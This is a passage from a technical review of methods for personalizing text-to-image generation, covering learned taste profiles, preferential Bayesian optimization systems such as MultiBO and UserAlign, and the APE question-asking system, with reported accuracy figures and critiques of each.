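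The predictor's lead over HPSv3 may not come from personalization either. The researchers used HPSv3 as it was, but trained their own predictor on slider ratings of images from the same two generators. A general model with the same training might have gained as much. The closest check is an experiment in which they removed one input at a time and averaged the results over all three datasets. Without user embeddings, accuracy fell from 73.1% to 71.2% for people in the training data. For new users, it rose from 70.6% to 71.9%, so the blended embeddings meant to help them made predictions worse. Removing demographics lowered accuracy for new users by only 0.3 points.

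With all information about the user blanked out, however, the predictor was hardly better than HPSv3 at identifying which of two images had the higher average rating (68.0% against 67.7%). This suggests that it was not a much better general model. But blanking out inputs that a model normally relies on can lower its accuracy, so the comparison may understate how good a general model with the same training would be.

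Personalization shows more clearly on image pairs that users disagree about. If one person prefers image A and another prefers image B, a general model gives both the same answer, so it is right half the time. On such pairs, the predictor was right 61.4% of the time for people in the training data and 55.2% for new users. A user embedding learned from a long record of ratings is clearly useful. For new users the benefit is small, and some of it may come from demographics rather than from the 15 ratings.

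Maerten and colleagues attribute much of the remaining error to near-ties. If a person rates one image 71 and another 73, the test counts this as a preference, although the person might reverse the order the next day. When they excluded pairs rated less than about one step apart on the slider's five labels, accuracy rose to nearly 80%. But the general models also improved, and the lead over HPSv3 grew only slightly. The increase therefore mainly shows that strong preferences are easier to predict, whether or not they are personal.

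The researchers also derived these pairs from separate ratings instead of asking people to choose between two images. This may matter little for taste, since in Shah and colleagues' experiments, scoring advertising taglines was almost as consistent as comparing them directly.

### Tests on real choices

Two other studies used Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of real users' choices between generated images. In *Learning User Preferences for Image Generation Models*, Mo, Ba and colleagues (2025) gave eight of a user's earlier pairs to a language model that can read images, marking the liked and the disliked image in each pair. The model then predicted the user's choice in a new pair.

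*Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method closer to the weighted sums described earlier. A network scores each image on 50 visual dimensions, and the system uses the Bradley–Terry model to fit a weight for each dimension to the user's choices. Each weight is the sum of a part shared by all users and a personal deviation. A penalty keeps the deviation small unless the user's choices support a larger one.

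| Study | People tested | Answers per person | Accuracy of personal model | Accuracy of general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maerten and colleagues | 27 new users | 15 ratings | 66.3% | 64.3% (HPSv3) |
| Mo and colleagues | 70 test users | 8 pairs | 61.7% | 57.7% (PickScore, trained on the same data) |
| Bai and colleagues | 631 users, all with choices in the training data | At least 11 pairs, more than 60 for most | 77.1% | 69.5% (same method, with one set of weights for everyone) |

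The accuracy figures can't be compared between rows because the images, the users and the amount of data differ. The gap within each row is more informative, and Bai and colleagues offer the best comparison because their general model uses the same method without personal weights. Personal weights added 5.5 to 7.9 points to accuracy, depending on how many choices a user had made, and even users with 11 to 20 training pairs benefited. However, the same users' choices also helped to train the network that scores the images, so this did not test a cold start.

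Predicting someone else's taste is also hard for people. Mo and colleagues asked ten experts to study users' earlier choices and predict the next choice in 200 cases. The experts were right 57.6% of the time, and the model was right 60.5% of the time.

### How much of taste is personal

These gains look small compared with estimates of how much tastes differ. According to *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment* (2024), studies commonly find that individual differences explain at least half of the variance in aesthetic judgments. If that is right, a model that predicted only the average opinion of each image would leave at least half of that variance unexplained.

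But a rating that departs from the average can reflect a lasting taste or a passing mood. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (2016) separates the two by having people rate the same artworks and faces in two sessions. An unusually high rating counts as private taste if the person gives it both times, and as noise if they give it only once. A system can predict only the part that repeats. PAMELA's published results include no such repeat test, so how close 66.3% is to the highest possible score is unknown.

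Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, measured how much of the personal part of people's judgments a model can predict. He reanalysed ten public datasets in which about 20,000 raters judged faces, artworks, photographs and jokes. For the LAPIS artworks, predictions from a model of average taste had a correlation of 0.43 with a person's actual ratings, where 1 would be perfect. After learning from 100 of the person's ratings, the best personal model reached 0.58. The average-taste model therefore explained roughly 19% of the variance in a person's ratings, and the personal model roughly 33%.

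Most of this improvement took only a few ratings. In a simpler version of the model, 20 ratings gave about three quarters of the gain from 100. This fits Gwern's impression that his Midjourney ratings soon stopped helping, although he put the point at about 400 ratings.

Higashi also found that people mostly agreed on which qualities made a face attractive but differed in how much each quality mattered to them. With artworks, some people had opposite preferences. Most raters in LAPIS preferred figurative art to abstract art, but 28% preferred abstract art, so a system that assumes average taste would predict the opposite of their preference.

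Preferences varied continuously, with most people near the middle and some far to either side, so these 28% were not a separate group of abstract-art lovers. This is a problem for Mo and colleagues' method, which assumes that users fall into distinct groups with similar tastes. A continuous range fits better with methods that describe each user as a blend of other users, as in PAMELA, or as a mixture of a few basic types, as in *PIPE* (Ryu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026).

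The size of the personal part also depends on who is rating. When 129 university students in Japan and China rated some of the same artworks, the personal model improved the correlation only from 0.47 to 0.51. Higashi found that the smaller number of raters and ratings did not explain the small gain, but could not tell whether the cause was culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale. A company that tests a profile system on one group of users may therefore get a very different result with another.

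The same students also rated fashion and landscapes. Those whose taste was close to the majority's in one kind of image tended to be close to it in the others too. But students who preferred the opposite of what the majority liked in one kind were no more or less likely to do so in another. This gives some support to keeping separate profiles for separate kinds of work, as Midjourney allows.

Demographics are only weakly related to individual taste in images. Higashi could hardly recover people's age or sex from their learned tastes, which fits the small contribution of demographics in PAMELA. Maerten and colleagues, however, found that images tuned for younger people had more saturated colours. These findings are compatible, because age groups can differ on average even when tastes vary so much within each group that age is a poor guide to an individual's taste.

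### Images tuned to one viewer

Maerten and colleagues also used their predictor to search for prompts that would produce images a particular user prefers. A language model wrote 20 variations of a prompt, changing the lighting, composition or mood but keeping the subject. An image generator drew each one, and the predictor scored the images for that user. The highest-scoring prompt was the starting point for the next round, for up to five rounds.

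The process gave consistent results for the same user. In two separate runs for one person, a prompt about plants on a concrete wall moved towards a weathered wall in a mystical forest. For another person, it moved towards low camera angles and vibrant colours. As with niji's three identical profiles, this shows that the system is repeatable, but not that its results match the person's taste.

The researchers therefore showed people pairs of images made from the same original prompt and asked which they preferred. They collected 7,650 comparisons over 18 prompts, with images tuned to six users. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the choices and converted the utilities to the Elo scale used in chess. One unit of utility is about 174 Elo points. The last column shows each score as the chance of beating the untuned image.

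| Image | Score | Chance of beating the untuned image |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the viewer | 1065 | 57% |
| Tuned to another user | 1038 | 53% |
| Untuned | 1016 | 50% |
| Tuned with HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Tuned with Q-Align, another general model | 922 | 37% |

Tuning an image to the viewer raised its score by 49 points. Tuning it to someone else raised the score by 22 points, which reflects a general improvement, so the other 27 points are the benefit of personalization. With a 27-point advantage, people would choose the image tuned to them over one tuned to somebody else about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if personalization had no benefit.

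All six users were in the training data, so the system had an embedding for each of them, learned from their own ratings. A new user with 15 ratings would probably benefit less, because accuracy was much lower for new users when people disagreed. But the experiment avoids the weakness of the slider data, because participants chose directly between images. It shows that a model trained on ratings can predict at least some real choices.

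The general reward models gave poor results even though HPSv3 was nearly as accurate as the PAMELA predictor at ranking existing images. Tuning searches for whatever gets the highest score, including images that the model overrates. With HPSv3 and Q-Align, this led to an oversaturated, artificial look. A model that ranks existing images accurately may therefore still be a poor target for generating new ones.

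### ViPer's written comments

Salehi, Shafiei and colleagues (2024) reported a much larger personal effect for an earlier system, *ViPer*, which asked people to write freely about what they liked and disliked in a few images. They argued that a choice or a ranking doesn't reveal the reasons behind it. Someone who likes cool colours but dislikes pixel art can't express both by choosing or ranking a piece of pixel art in cool colours, but can easily do so in a comment.

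A language model that can read images converts the comments into lists of liked and disliked attributes, such as "gloomy" or "vibrant colors". The researchers compiled about 500 attributes as a starting vocabulary, which Bai and colleagues later condensed into their 50 dimensions. Because no suitable data existed, they trained the model on comments that GPT-4 wrote for 5,000 simulated users. To personalize an image, ViPer adds the liked attributes to the embedding of the prompt and subtracts the disliked ones. A slider controls the strength of the effect.

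Twenty people tested ViPer after commenting on 8 to 20 images each. For each prompt, they ranked eight images, one of which ViPer had made for them. When the other seven were not personalized, people ranked the image made for them first 86.1% of the time. When the other seven were made for other participants, they still did so 65.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. The second test resembles niji's shuffled stack of pictures, for which niji gave no numbers.

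If the seven rivals were equally appealing, 65.4% would correspond to a win rate of about 93% in pairs under the Bradley–Terry model, compared with 54% for PAMELA. Several differences could explain the gap. ViPer can change an image's whole style, whereas PAMELA's tuning only rewrote the prompt. Salehi and colleagues also tried to limit the overlap between participants' tastes. People who had just written that they liked muted colours may also have looked for the image that matched their own words.

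Comments also have drawbacks. Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that some people find it hard to explain what they like, and that the image generator's limit on prompt length can make it ignore some attributes.

### Who judges the result

Asking users to judge their own images is slow and expensive, so many studies use a substitute. *Premier* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) learns user embeddings for 1,000 people from images they like. Like PAMELA, it describes a new user as a weighted combination of earlier users, but it finds the weights by training on eight of the new user's liked images rather than by comparing summaries. The combination worked better than training an embedding from scratch when the user had supplied fewer than eight images. But it needed a large pool of earlier users, and its score fell from 0.70 to 0.50 when the pool shrank from 1,000 people to 100.

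That score comes from a model that ViPer's developers built to predict whether a user would like an image. Premier scored 0.69 and ViPer 0.52. But when Mo and colleagues tested the scoring model on real users' choices, it was right only 55.2% of the time. Wang and colleagues also put ViPer at a disadvantage by giving it automatic captions of the liked images instead of users' comments. Forty outside experts also preferred Premier's images, but they were guessing what other people would like, and the experts in the earlier study did only slightly better than chance at that.

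Bai and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 ten of a user's earlier choices and had it judge between a personalized image and an ordinary one. It picked the personalized image 63% of the time. General measures of image quality did not consistently improve, so GPT-5.5 was probably responding to how well the image matched the user's earlier choices. Whether the users would have agreed is unknown.

In *Visual Personalization Turing Test* (2026), Abdal, Burgess and colleagues propose a different test, which a system passes if a judge cannot distinguish its output from something a given person might plausibly create or share. To avoid using private data, they had a language model invent 10,000 people, each with descriptions of 30 images they might have posted. For a new request, their system finds suitable details in these descriptions, such as clothing or lighting, and adds them to the prompt. Twenty annotators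 gave about 6,000 ratings, from 0 to 5, of how well images fitted the invented people. The average was 1.64 for images made without information about the person and 3.34 for images from their system.

This measures whether an image fits what is known about someone, not whether they would like it. A keen hiker who posts mountain photographs may want something quite different on the living-room wall, and if the hiker is invented, there is no real person to ask.

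## Searching for one image or answer through repeated choices

In the PAMELA experiments, a trained predictor chose between candidate images on the user's behalf. When a user needs only one good image, a system can instead show them the candidates and use their choices to decide what to make next, without modeling their general taste or keeping a profile. The usual method is preferential Bayesian optimization.

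### How the search works

Suppose a photo editor has one slider for brightness and one for contrast. Each combination of slider positions is a setting, and each setting has a utility for the user, which the system cannot observe. Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*, explain how to look for the best setting using only the user's choices:

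1. The system starts with a Gaussian process, a model that gives every setting an estimated utility and an uncertainty. At first, these are the same for all settings.
2. The system shows the user images made with two or more settings, and the user picks one.
3. Bayes' rule updates the model, using the Bradley–Terry formula or Thurstone's normal curve for the probability of the choice. The estimate for the chosen setting rises and the estimate for the rejected one falls.
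4. A rule scores every setting on how promising and how uncertain it is. The system shows the setting with the highest score next.
5. The process repeats until the user is satisfied or the rounds run out.

The Gaussian process assumes that similar settings have similar utilities, so each choice also changes the estimates for settings the user has not seen. In a common version, the correlation between two settings a distance d apart is exp(−d²/2), which is 0.61 at a distance of 1, 0.14 at 2 and 0.01 at 3. The search therefore depends heavily on how large a change in brightness counts as a distance of 1. If the unit is too large, the model smooths over differences that the user cares about, while a unit that is too small means each choice barely changes the estimates for other settings. Brochu and colleagues consider these prior assumptions critical to an efficient search, but a designer often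 has to make them with little data.

A Gaussian process can represent tastes that a weighted sum of the slider positions cannot, such as a preference for medium brightness. With a weighted sum, more brightness always raises an image's score or always lowers it.

### One round with three settings

Suppose the system has three settings to consider, with these estimates:

| Setting | Estimate | Uncertainty | Estimate plus uncertainty | Expected improvement |
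|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Less than 0.001 |

One common rule scores each setting as follows:

score = estimate + κ × uncertainty

The designer chooses κ, which controls how much the search favours uncertain settings. If κ is 1, B has the highest score, so the system shows B next. B's estimated utility is lower than A's, but B could turn out to be much better, whereas the estimate for A is already quite precise. If κ were below 0.4, A would score highest, so the system would show A and learn little. C scores lower than B at any κ because B has both a higher estimate and a higher uncertainty.

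The last column shows expected improvement, another popular rule. This is the average amount by which a setting would exceed the best current estimate (here 1.0), counting any shortfall as zero. It also selects B.

The system now shows B beside A, its current favourite. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the user has about a 45% chance of picking B if the utilities of A and B are otherwise unrelated. B's estimated utility rises from 0.8 to about 0.98 if the user picks B and falls to about 0.65 if they pick A. Either way, its uncertainty only falls from 0.60 to about 0.58. One choice changes so little because the gaps between these utilities are small compared with the randomness the model assumes in people's answers.

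### From pairs to a grid

In 2007, Brochu and colleagues first presented a gallery that used the method to design materials for computer graphics. Several parameters control how a surface reflects light, and they interact in ways that are hard to predict. An artist may know how the surface should look without knowing which parameters to change. The gallery showed two images at a time, and the user picked the one closer to what they wanted.

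Five people tested the system by looking for a given target image among 38 materials. One image in each pair was always the current favourite, and the researchers compared three ways of choosing the other, with 50 trials of each. Users needed 18.4 clicks on average when the system chose at random, and 8.6 when it used expected improvement. Choosing at random was hardly better than looking through the 38 materials one by one in random order, which would take 19.5 steps on average.

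Always showing the most uncertain setting took 17.9 clicks, almost as many as choosing at random. Brochu and colleagues suspect that this rule kept selecting extreme settings, which revealed little about the others. They conclude that a system looking for one image should concentrate on promising settings and not try to learn the user's utility for every setting. A system that builds a lasting profile has more reason to learn about a wide range of images.

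Later systems let the user give more information in each round. In 2017, Yuki Koyama and others replaced the pair with a slider, which let the user choose any point between the current favourite and the setting with the highest expected improvement. *Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* (Koyama, Sato and Goto, 2020) then replaced the slider with a grid of 25 images.

The grid shows a flat slice through the space of settings, with the current favourite in the centre. The images change gradually across the grid, so the user can see which changes help. When they click an image, the grid zooms in around it and shows finer variations. After four clicks, the round ends and the system records that the user prefers the final image to the images at the centre and four corners of the original slice. It then chooses a new slice, which always includes the setting with the highest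 expected improvement.

In simulations with 5 to 20 parameters, the grid came closer to the best setting than the slider after the same number of rounds, even when the system chose the slices at random. Carefully chosen slices were significantly better than random ones only after several rounds, and in the 20-parameter test only after ten. The grid's early advantage therefore came mostly from the format, although each round with the grid took more clicks.

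Six people then used the grid to improve the colours of two photographs, with 12 parameters to adjust. They were satisfied after an average of 5.4 rounds, or roughly 80 seconds. Five of the six described themselves as novices. The participants did not try any other interface, so the study does not show whether ordinary sliders would have taken longer. Li, Liao and Holz (2025) built on the same grid in *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences*. In their version without data from earlier users, people needed 9.5 rounds to give a photograph a particular look, such as "warm".

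### MultiBO: choosing among four generated images

Photo editors have a limited number of sliders, but an image generator can produce almost anything. In *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*, Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to image generators in a system called MultiBO, released that February. It is for people who have a specific picture in mind, such as the street they grew up on, and can't get any closer to it by rewriting the prompt. The researchers' idea is that they can still recognise which of several images is closest.

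The user writes a prompt and gets a starting image. MultiBO then shows four variations, and the user picks the one closest to the picture they have in mind. They can pick several if those seem equally close or each gets something right. They never have to name a feature such as the lighting or the camera angle. MultiBO uses the choice to make four new images and continues for 50 rounds, so the user sees about 200 images.

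Allowing several picks makes each answer more informative. If the user can pick any number of images from one to four, there are 15 possible answers, which can provide up to 3.9 bits instead of the 2 bits from a single pick. MultiBO's formula for such answers also uses the number of picks. Picking three of the four images suggests that all three are good, whereas a single pick only shows that one image is better than the others.

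The image generator starts from random noise and removes it in steps, and its internal features determine where objects go and their shape, colour and texture. MultiBO shifts, stretches, rotates and bends these features during the first fifth of the steps, rather than changing pixels directly. A small set of numbers describes each change, and MultiBO uses the Gaussian process to search over those numbers. To choose the next four images, it finds the setting with the highest expected improvement and places four points between that setting and the current favourite. It then varies each point in the directions that seem to affect the user's choices most.

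Rajagopalan and colleagues tested MultiBO on SDXL, an image generator from 2023. For each test, a person chose a target image and a starting image that resembled it. Thirty volunteers then compared the final images from eight methods and picked the two closest to the target. The table shows five of these methods. Its last column gives the distance from the target on LPIPS, a standard measure of how different two images look, with 0 meaning no difference.

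| Method | What guided it | Win rate with volunteers | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBO | A person's choices among four images | 70.8% | 0.55 |
| MultiBO without a person | LPIPS, measured against the target | 31.8% | 0.59 |
| DEMON | A person's choices, scored as +1 or −1 | 15.6% | Not reported |
| MultiBO without a person | A general model of attractive images | 11.3% | 0.64 |
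| IterComp | Training on general preferences | 6.5% | 0.70 |

The last two methods had no information about the target, so their poor results are unsurprising. The version of MultiBO that used LPIPS could measure the distance to the target directly, but the version with a person came closer even when measured by LPIPS. Rajagopalan and colleagues suggest that people can switch their attention between the overall scene and small details as the search goes on. DEMON also used a person's choices, but it searched a much larger space and stopped improving after about 30 rounds.

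Having a person choose also prevented a problem that PAMELA found with general reward models. Two other methods that optimized for an aesthetic score scored highly but produced very poor images.

Offering four images instead of two reduced the distance from the target after 50 rounds from 0.68 to 0.55. Six images reduced it only to 0.54, and with ten it rose to 0.64. Rajagopalan and colleagues think people choose less reliably when they have too many options. Sequential Gallery showed 25 images at once, but in an orderly grid, which is probably easier to scan than ten separate variations.

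These results leave some doubt about how well MultiBO would work in ordinary use. The 30 volunteers only judged the final images, and the paper does not report how many people did the searching. If only a few did, the results may depend on their patience and skill. The target was also a fixed image, whereas a memory of a childhood street may be vague or change as the person looks at alternatives.

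MultiBO takes a lot of effort for a single image, with 50 rounds and a wait before each. Midjourney users, by comparison, can start a profile with 40 ratings and apply it to every later prompt. Some MultiBO searches still did not reach the target. In the harder cases, the four images became equally good or equally bad, so the user's choices no longer guided the search. MultiBO can also make only the changes that its shifting and bending allow, so some targets may be unreachable in any number of rounds.

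### UserAlign: choosing from a pool of finished answers

A system can avoid the wait between rounds by generating all the candidates first. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with UserAlign, which works for text and images. It generates a pool of 20 answers for a question such as what to cook for dinner, or 40 images for an image request. Half of the pool comes from the plain request. For the other half, the generator first lists different interests people might have, then produces one candidate for each.

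UserAlign represents each candidate as an embedding and describes the user's taste as a set of weights on its numbers. It keeps track of every taste that is still possible given the answers so far. In each round, it shows two candidates:

- the favourite, which is the best candidate under the taste that fits the answers best
- the challenger, which is the candidate that could beat the favourite by the largest margin under any taste still possible

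UserAlign stops when no taste consistent with the user's choices so far would put the challenger ahead of the favourite by more than a set threshold, which is zero by default.

Pădurean and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini play users with different descriptions. They counted how often the simulated user preferred the final choice to the generator's default answer. In the table below, the looser stopping rule has a threshold of 0.5. The last column gives the number of comparisons in a simple knockout, where the winner of each pair faces the next candidate until none are left.

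| Task | Pool | Default stopping rule | Looser stopping rule | Knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 20 texts | 19.1 questions, 98.7% | 11.4 questions, 100% | 19 questions |
| Travel | 20 texts | 20.7 questions, 100% | 11.6 questions, 94.7% | 19 questions |
| General questions | 20 texts | 21.1 questions, 96.3% | 5.0 questions, 84.8% | 19 questions |
| Video game art | 40 images | 49.3 questions, 94.7% | 34.1 questions, 86.0% | 39 questions |

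At its default setting, UserAlign asked slightly more questions than a knockout, which would always find the best candidate for a user with consistent answers. UserAlign saves questions only if the user accepts a less certain result. It is much more useful with large pools. With 1,000 food answers, the simulated user preferred UserAlign's choice to the default answer 96.7% of the time after 20 questions, whereas a knockout would take 999 questions. But this is a weak test, since the simulated user preferred a random candidate from that pool to the default answer 52% of the time.

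UserAlign is fast because it assumes the user's answers are free of noise, so each answer permanently rules out some tastes. Pădurean and colleagues also tested a version that allows for noise as the Bradley–Terry model does. On the food questions, this version had not met the default stopping rule after 199 comparisons, and its choice beat the default answer only 84.7% of the time.

They defend the assumption by arguing that people usually have clear and stable preferences in a short session about one task. But even a user who picks the option they truly prefer 88% of the time has only about an 8% chance of giving 20 answers without a mistake. Some mistakes, such as a wrong choice between two poor candidates, do no harm, but others can eliminate the best candidate.

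UserAlign also handles contradictory answers poorly. If no taste fits all the answers, it keeps only the taste that fits them best. Under that taste, no challenger can beat the favourite, so the questions end. A user who contradicts themselves therefore gets fewer questions, even though there is more reason to doubt the result.

Most of the simulations could not show how much this matters, because the researchers set GPT-4o-mini to answer with as little randomness as possible. In one simple task, where only a dish's spiciness and its balance of meat and vegetables counted, they included simulated users with Bradley–Terry noise, and UserAlign still did well.

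A study with 960 online workers is a better test. Some played a character from a short description, while others followed their own taste. The researchers fixed the number of questions at 10 for text and 20 for images to keep the effort manageable, so they did not test the stopping rule on people. A session took about seven and a half minutes. The table shows how often people preferred the final choice to the default answer. The method used for comparison asked about random pairs and chose the candidate that best fitted the answers.

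| Task | UserAlign | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Food, playing a character | 89.2% | 78.3% |
| Food, own taste | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| Images, playing a character | 90.0% | 81.5% |
| Images, own taste | 82.4% | 79.2% |

Both methods did far better than a random candidate, which beat the default answer 42% to 47% of the time. But when people chose images by their own taste, UserAlign's lead over random pairs was only about three points, which could easily be due to chance with 120 people per method. One possible reason is that people are less consistent about their own taste than about a character with a few clear traits. The final test may also favour both methods, because participants had often seen and picked the final choice in earlier rounds, whereas the default answer was new to them.

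### Too many settings

The number of possible settings grows so quickly with the number of parameters that no search can cover them all. Brochu and colleagues give a formula for how many trials would guarantee a result close to the best. If each parameter runs from 0 to 1, the utility changes no faster than the settings do, and the result must be within 0.1 of the best, the formula gives 25 trials for two parameters and about 244 million for twelve. Bayesian optimization needs far fewer because it relies on prior assumptions and doesn't provide that guarantee.

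Even so, Koyama and colleagues report that the method performs poorly above about 20 parameters. A virtual character's face may have 50 parameters, and sometimes around 1,000, so a designer would have to pick out the relevant ones first. MultiBO faced the same problem because SDXL's representation has about 16,000 dimensions. Searching a 100-dimensional part of it produced final images that were further from the target than those from MultiBO's small set of changes (0.67 against 0.55). A smaller space is faster to search but may not contain the image the user wants. UserAlign has the same limitation because it can't offer anything better than the best candidate in its pool.

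### Tired users

These studies count rounds, clicks or minutes, which only roughly measure how tired people get. Fatigue is probably worst towards the end of a search, when the choices are also hardest because the remaining candidates are all close to the target and differ only slightly. The standard model assumes the same amount of noise throughout, so it gives a careless choice in round 45 as much weight as a careful one in round 5. Tired users may also make systematic errors. After long sessions, for example, Gwern had to resist voting for glossy images.

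### A target that moves

Koyama and colleagues assume that the user's preferences stay the same during the search, but acknowledge that this is not always true. One participant reported choosing images "based on criteria that I didn't have at the beginning". The participant saw this as a benefit of exploring, and the change doesn't necessarily matter if the user ends up with an image they like. The problem is that the system still uses the choices the user made under the old criteria.

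In the earlier example with muted and vivid images, a user who picks ten muted images and then decides they want vivid ones has to pick ten vivid images just to return the system to even odds. UserAlign would have more trouble, because the earlier answers may already have ruled out the user's new taste.

Koyama and colleagues suggest letting users discard some or all of their earlier choices at any time. This is simple, but users have to notice that their own criteria have changed. A system could instead give recent choices more weight automatically. That would help users whose target changes, but those whose target stays the same would have to answer more questions because their earlier choices would gradually count for less.

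## Picture questions that refine a prompt

MultiBO learns which image a user prefers but not why. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) presents APE, a system that also shows pictures and records the user's choice, but uses each set of pictures to learn what the user wants for one named feature, such as lighting. APE adds every answer to a list of requirements that the user can read and change, then turns the list into a prompt. A user who changes their mind can rewrite one line instead of making enough new choices to outweigh the earlier ones.

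### From a short prompt to a list of requirements

Wen and colleagues explain APE using the example of Sarah, who wants an app icon for her hiking club and has no experience writing prompts. She types "an app icon for hiking". APE asks what the main visual element should be and shows her several pictures of things such as mountains, backpacks, boots and trails. Sarah picks the mountain, and APE adds it to the list beside the questions. She can answer more questions or edit the list directly, and when she is happy with it, she clicks a button to generate the icon. If the result isn't right, she can continue from the same list.

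APE chooses each question in five steps:

1. A language model reads the list and proposes features that it leaves open. For a portrait, these might include facial expression and the direction of the gaze.
2. The model imagines several complete wishes that fit the list. One version of Sarah might want a flat blue mountain in a round badge, and another a hand-drawn peak at sunrise.
3. APE uses these imagined wishes to estimate how likely the user is to choose each option for each open feature.
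4. It scores the possible questions and asks the one with the highest score.
5. It adds the answer to the list, and the language model imagines new wishes that fit the longer list.

The imagined wishes replace the prior and posterior in the Bayesian methods. They let APE ask about features that no designer listed in advance, but the accuracy of the probabilities depends on how well the language model predicts what people want. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the model may reproduce cultural or aesthetic biases from its training data.

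APE generates one labelled picture for each option, changing only the part of the prompt that describes the queried feature. It keeps all other settings the same, including the random seed, which sets the noise the generator starts from. This is close to the controlled comparison that Gwern wanted from Midjourney. The control is probably imperfect because an image generator responds to the whole prompt at once. Replacing a mountain with a boot may also change the colours or layout, and a user may then pick whichever picture looks better.

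If none of the options fits, the user can choose "Other" and type an answer instead of having to pick an inaccurate option.

A language model also writes the final prompt. It first drafts guidelines for prompting the particular image generator, then follows them to turn the list into a description. One study participant began with 21 words about a large bedroom with a fireplace and a four-poster bed. After six images, the prompt had 160 words and specified pastel murals, glossy white furniture and a stone fireplace surround.

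### The selection rule

APE scores each question with a simple formula:

value = weight of the feature × uncertainty about the answer

The weight measures how much the feature affects the match between the image and what the user wants. The uncertainty is the entropy of the possible answers. The table gives two questions for Sarah's icon, with illustrative weights and probabilities that do not come from Wen and colleagues.

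| Question | Weight | Probabilities of the four answers | Uncertainty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the main element? | 0.9 | 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 1.36 bits | 1.22 |
| What texture does the background have? | 0.5 | 25% each | 2 bits | 1.00 |

APE would ask Sarah about the main element before the background texture because the main element matters more to the icon, even though APE can predict her answer about it better. Once she answers, asking that question again would have no value, so APE would ask about the texture next.

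The rule assumes that answers are reliable, so one answer removes all uncertainty about a feature. Like always asking the least predictable question, it doesn't distinguish an unknown preference from an absent one. Suppose the background texture had a weight of 0.7. Its value would be 1.4, so APE would ask about it first. But if Sarah cares so little about textures that she clicks her favourite only 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, 1.36 of the 2 bits are noise. The expected information gain is then 0.64 bits, or 0.45 after weighting. The question about the main element would still have a value of 1.22 if she answers it reliably.

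*Beyond Labels* (2026), which uses questions to learn how people label words, subtracts this noise the same way Houlsby and colleagues do. Its rule avoids asking about neutral words such as "table", where most of the uncertainty comes from inconsistent labelling. APE does not subtract this noise, and it records a careless click as a firm requirement.

The weights are also hard to estimate, because they depend on a purpose that the user may not have mentioned. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses a breakfast scene to argue that the food usually matters more than the wood of the table. But *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) points out that the table may matter more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

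M R and colleagues define a question's value as how much its answer is expected to improve the quality of the best result, so a question has no value if no answer to it would change the image. The exact value is hard to calculate, so they trained a language model to ask useful questions. They hid details from long image descriptions and rewarded the model for recovering them from a simulated user. When it could ask one question per hidden detail, the trained model recovered 78% of the details, compared with 28% for the untrained one. Both recovered about 14% without asking anything, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guessing.

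Hahn and colleagues found that a formula much like APE's could do worse than a language model with good instructions. One of their systems chose each question by multiplying importance by entropy. Another told a language model to ask relevant, easy questions that reduced uncertainty and didn't repeat earlier ones. On 30 artistic and design-oriented images, human raters judged the instructed model's picture closest to the target in content 37% of the time, against 19% for the formula's. For style, the figures were 64% and 18%.

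This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the formula, because the system that used it also built its questions from a rigid template. In one case, that system asked whether the picture should contain a cake the user had already mentioned. The instructed model asked broader questions, sometimes several at once, which drew out more information but were harder to answer. A simulated user answered them, so the comparison didn't count the extra effort against the instructed model.

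### Tests with simulated users

Wen and colleagues tested APE on 59 tasks, with GPT-4o-mini simulating the user. Thirty tasks came from DesignBench, Hahn and colleagues' image collection, and for these the simulated user could see a target image. The other 29 came from IDEA-Bench, a set of professional design tasks such as logos and posters, for which the simulated user had a written brief. Each session lasted at most 15 rounds, and the researchers ran every task five times.

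They compared APE with the initial prompt, with automatic rewriting of that prompt, and with a simpler method in which a language model chose the questions without the selection rule. The table shows three of their ten measures, with 95% confidence intervals. DreamSim and DINOv2 measure how similar the final image is to the target, and higher scores are better.

| Measure | Initial prompt | Automatic rewriting | Simpler questioning | APE |
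|---|---|---|---|---|
| DesignBench, DreamSim | 0.64 ± 0.16 | 0.63 ± 0.15 | 0.64 ± 0.08 | 0.65 ± 0.08 |
| IDEA-Bench, DreamSim | 0.55 ± 0.21 | 0.56 ± 0.18 | 0.61 ± 0.09 | 0.62 ± 0.09 |
| IDEA-Bench, DINOv2 | 0.47 ± 0.32 | 0.51 ± 0.30 | 0.60 ± 0.14 | 0.61 ± 0.14 |

APE had the best average on eight of the ten measures, but its largest lead over simpler questioning was about 0.02, and their confidence intervals overlapped on all ten. The overlap does not prove that the methods are equally good. Both were tested on the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might reveal a small but consistent difference. The averages support asking questions more strongly than they support using APE's rule to choose them, although even the gains over the initial prompt have overlapping intervals.

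On IDEA-Bench's interior design tasks, the DINOv2 score rose from 0.36 with the initial prompt to 0.67 with APE, but simpler questioning also raised it to 0.62. Across the benchmark's nine types of task and two measures of image similarity, APE's interval was entirely above that of simpler questioning in only two of 18 comparisons, one for architecture and one for sculpture.

For business cards, simpler questioning did better on both measures (0.58 against 0.50 on DINOv2 and 0.53 against 0.51 on DreamSim), although these intervals overlap too. Wen and colleagues suggest that a tightly constrained task leaves few choices, so careful selection adds little. The result could also be due to chance, since there were only about three tasks of each type.

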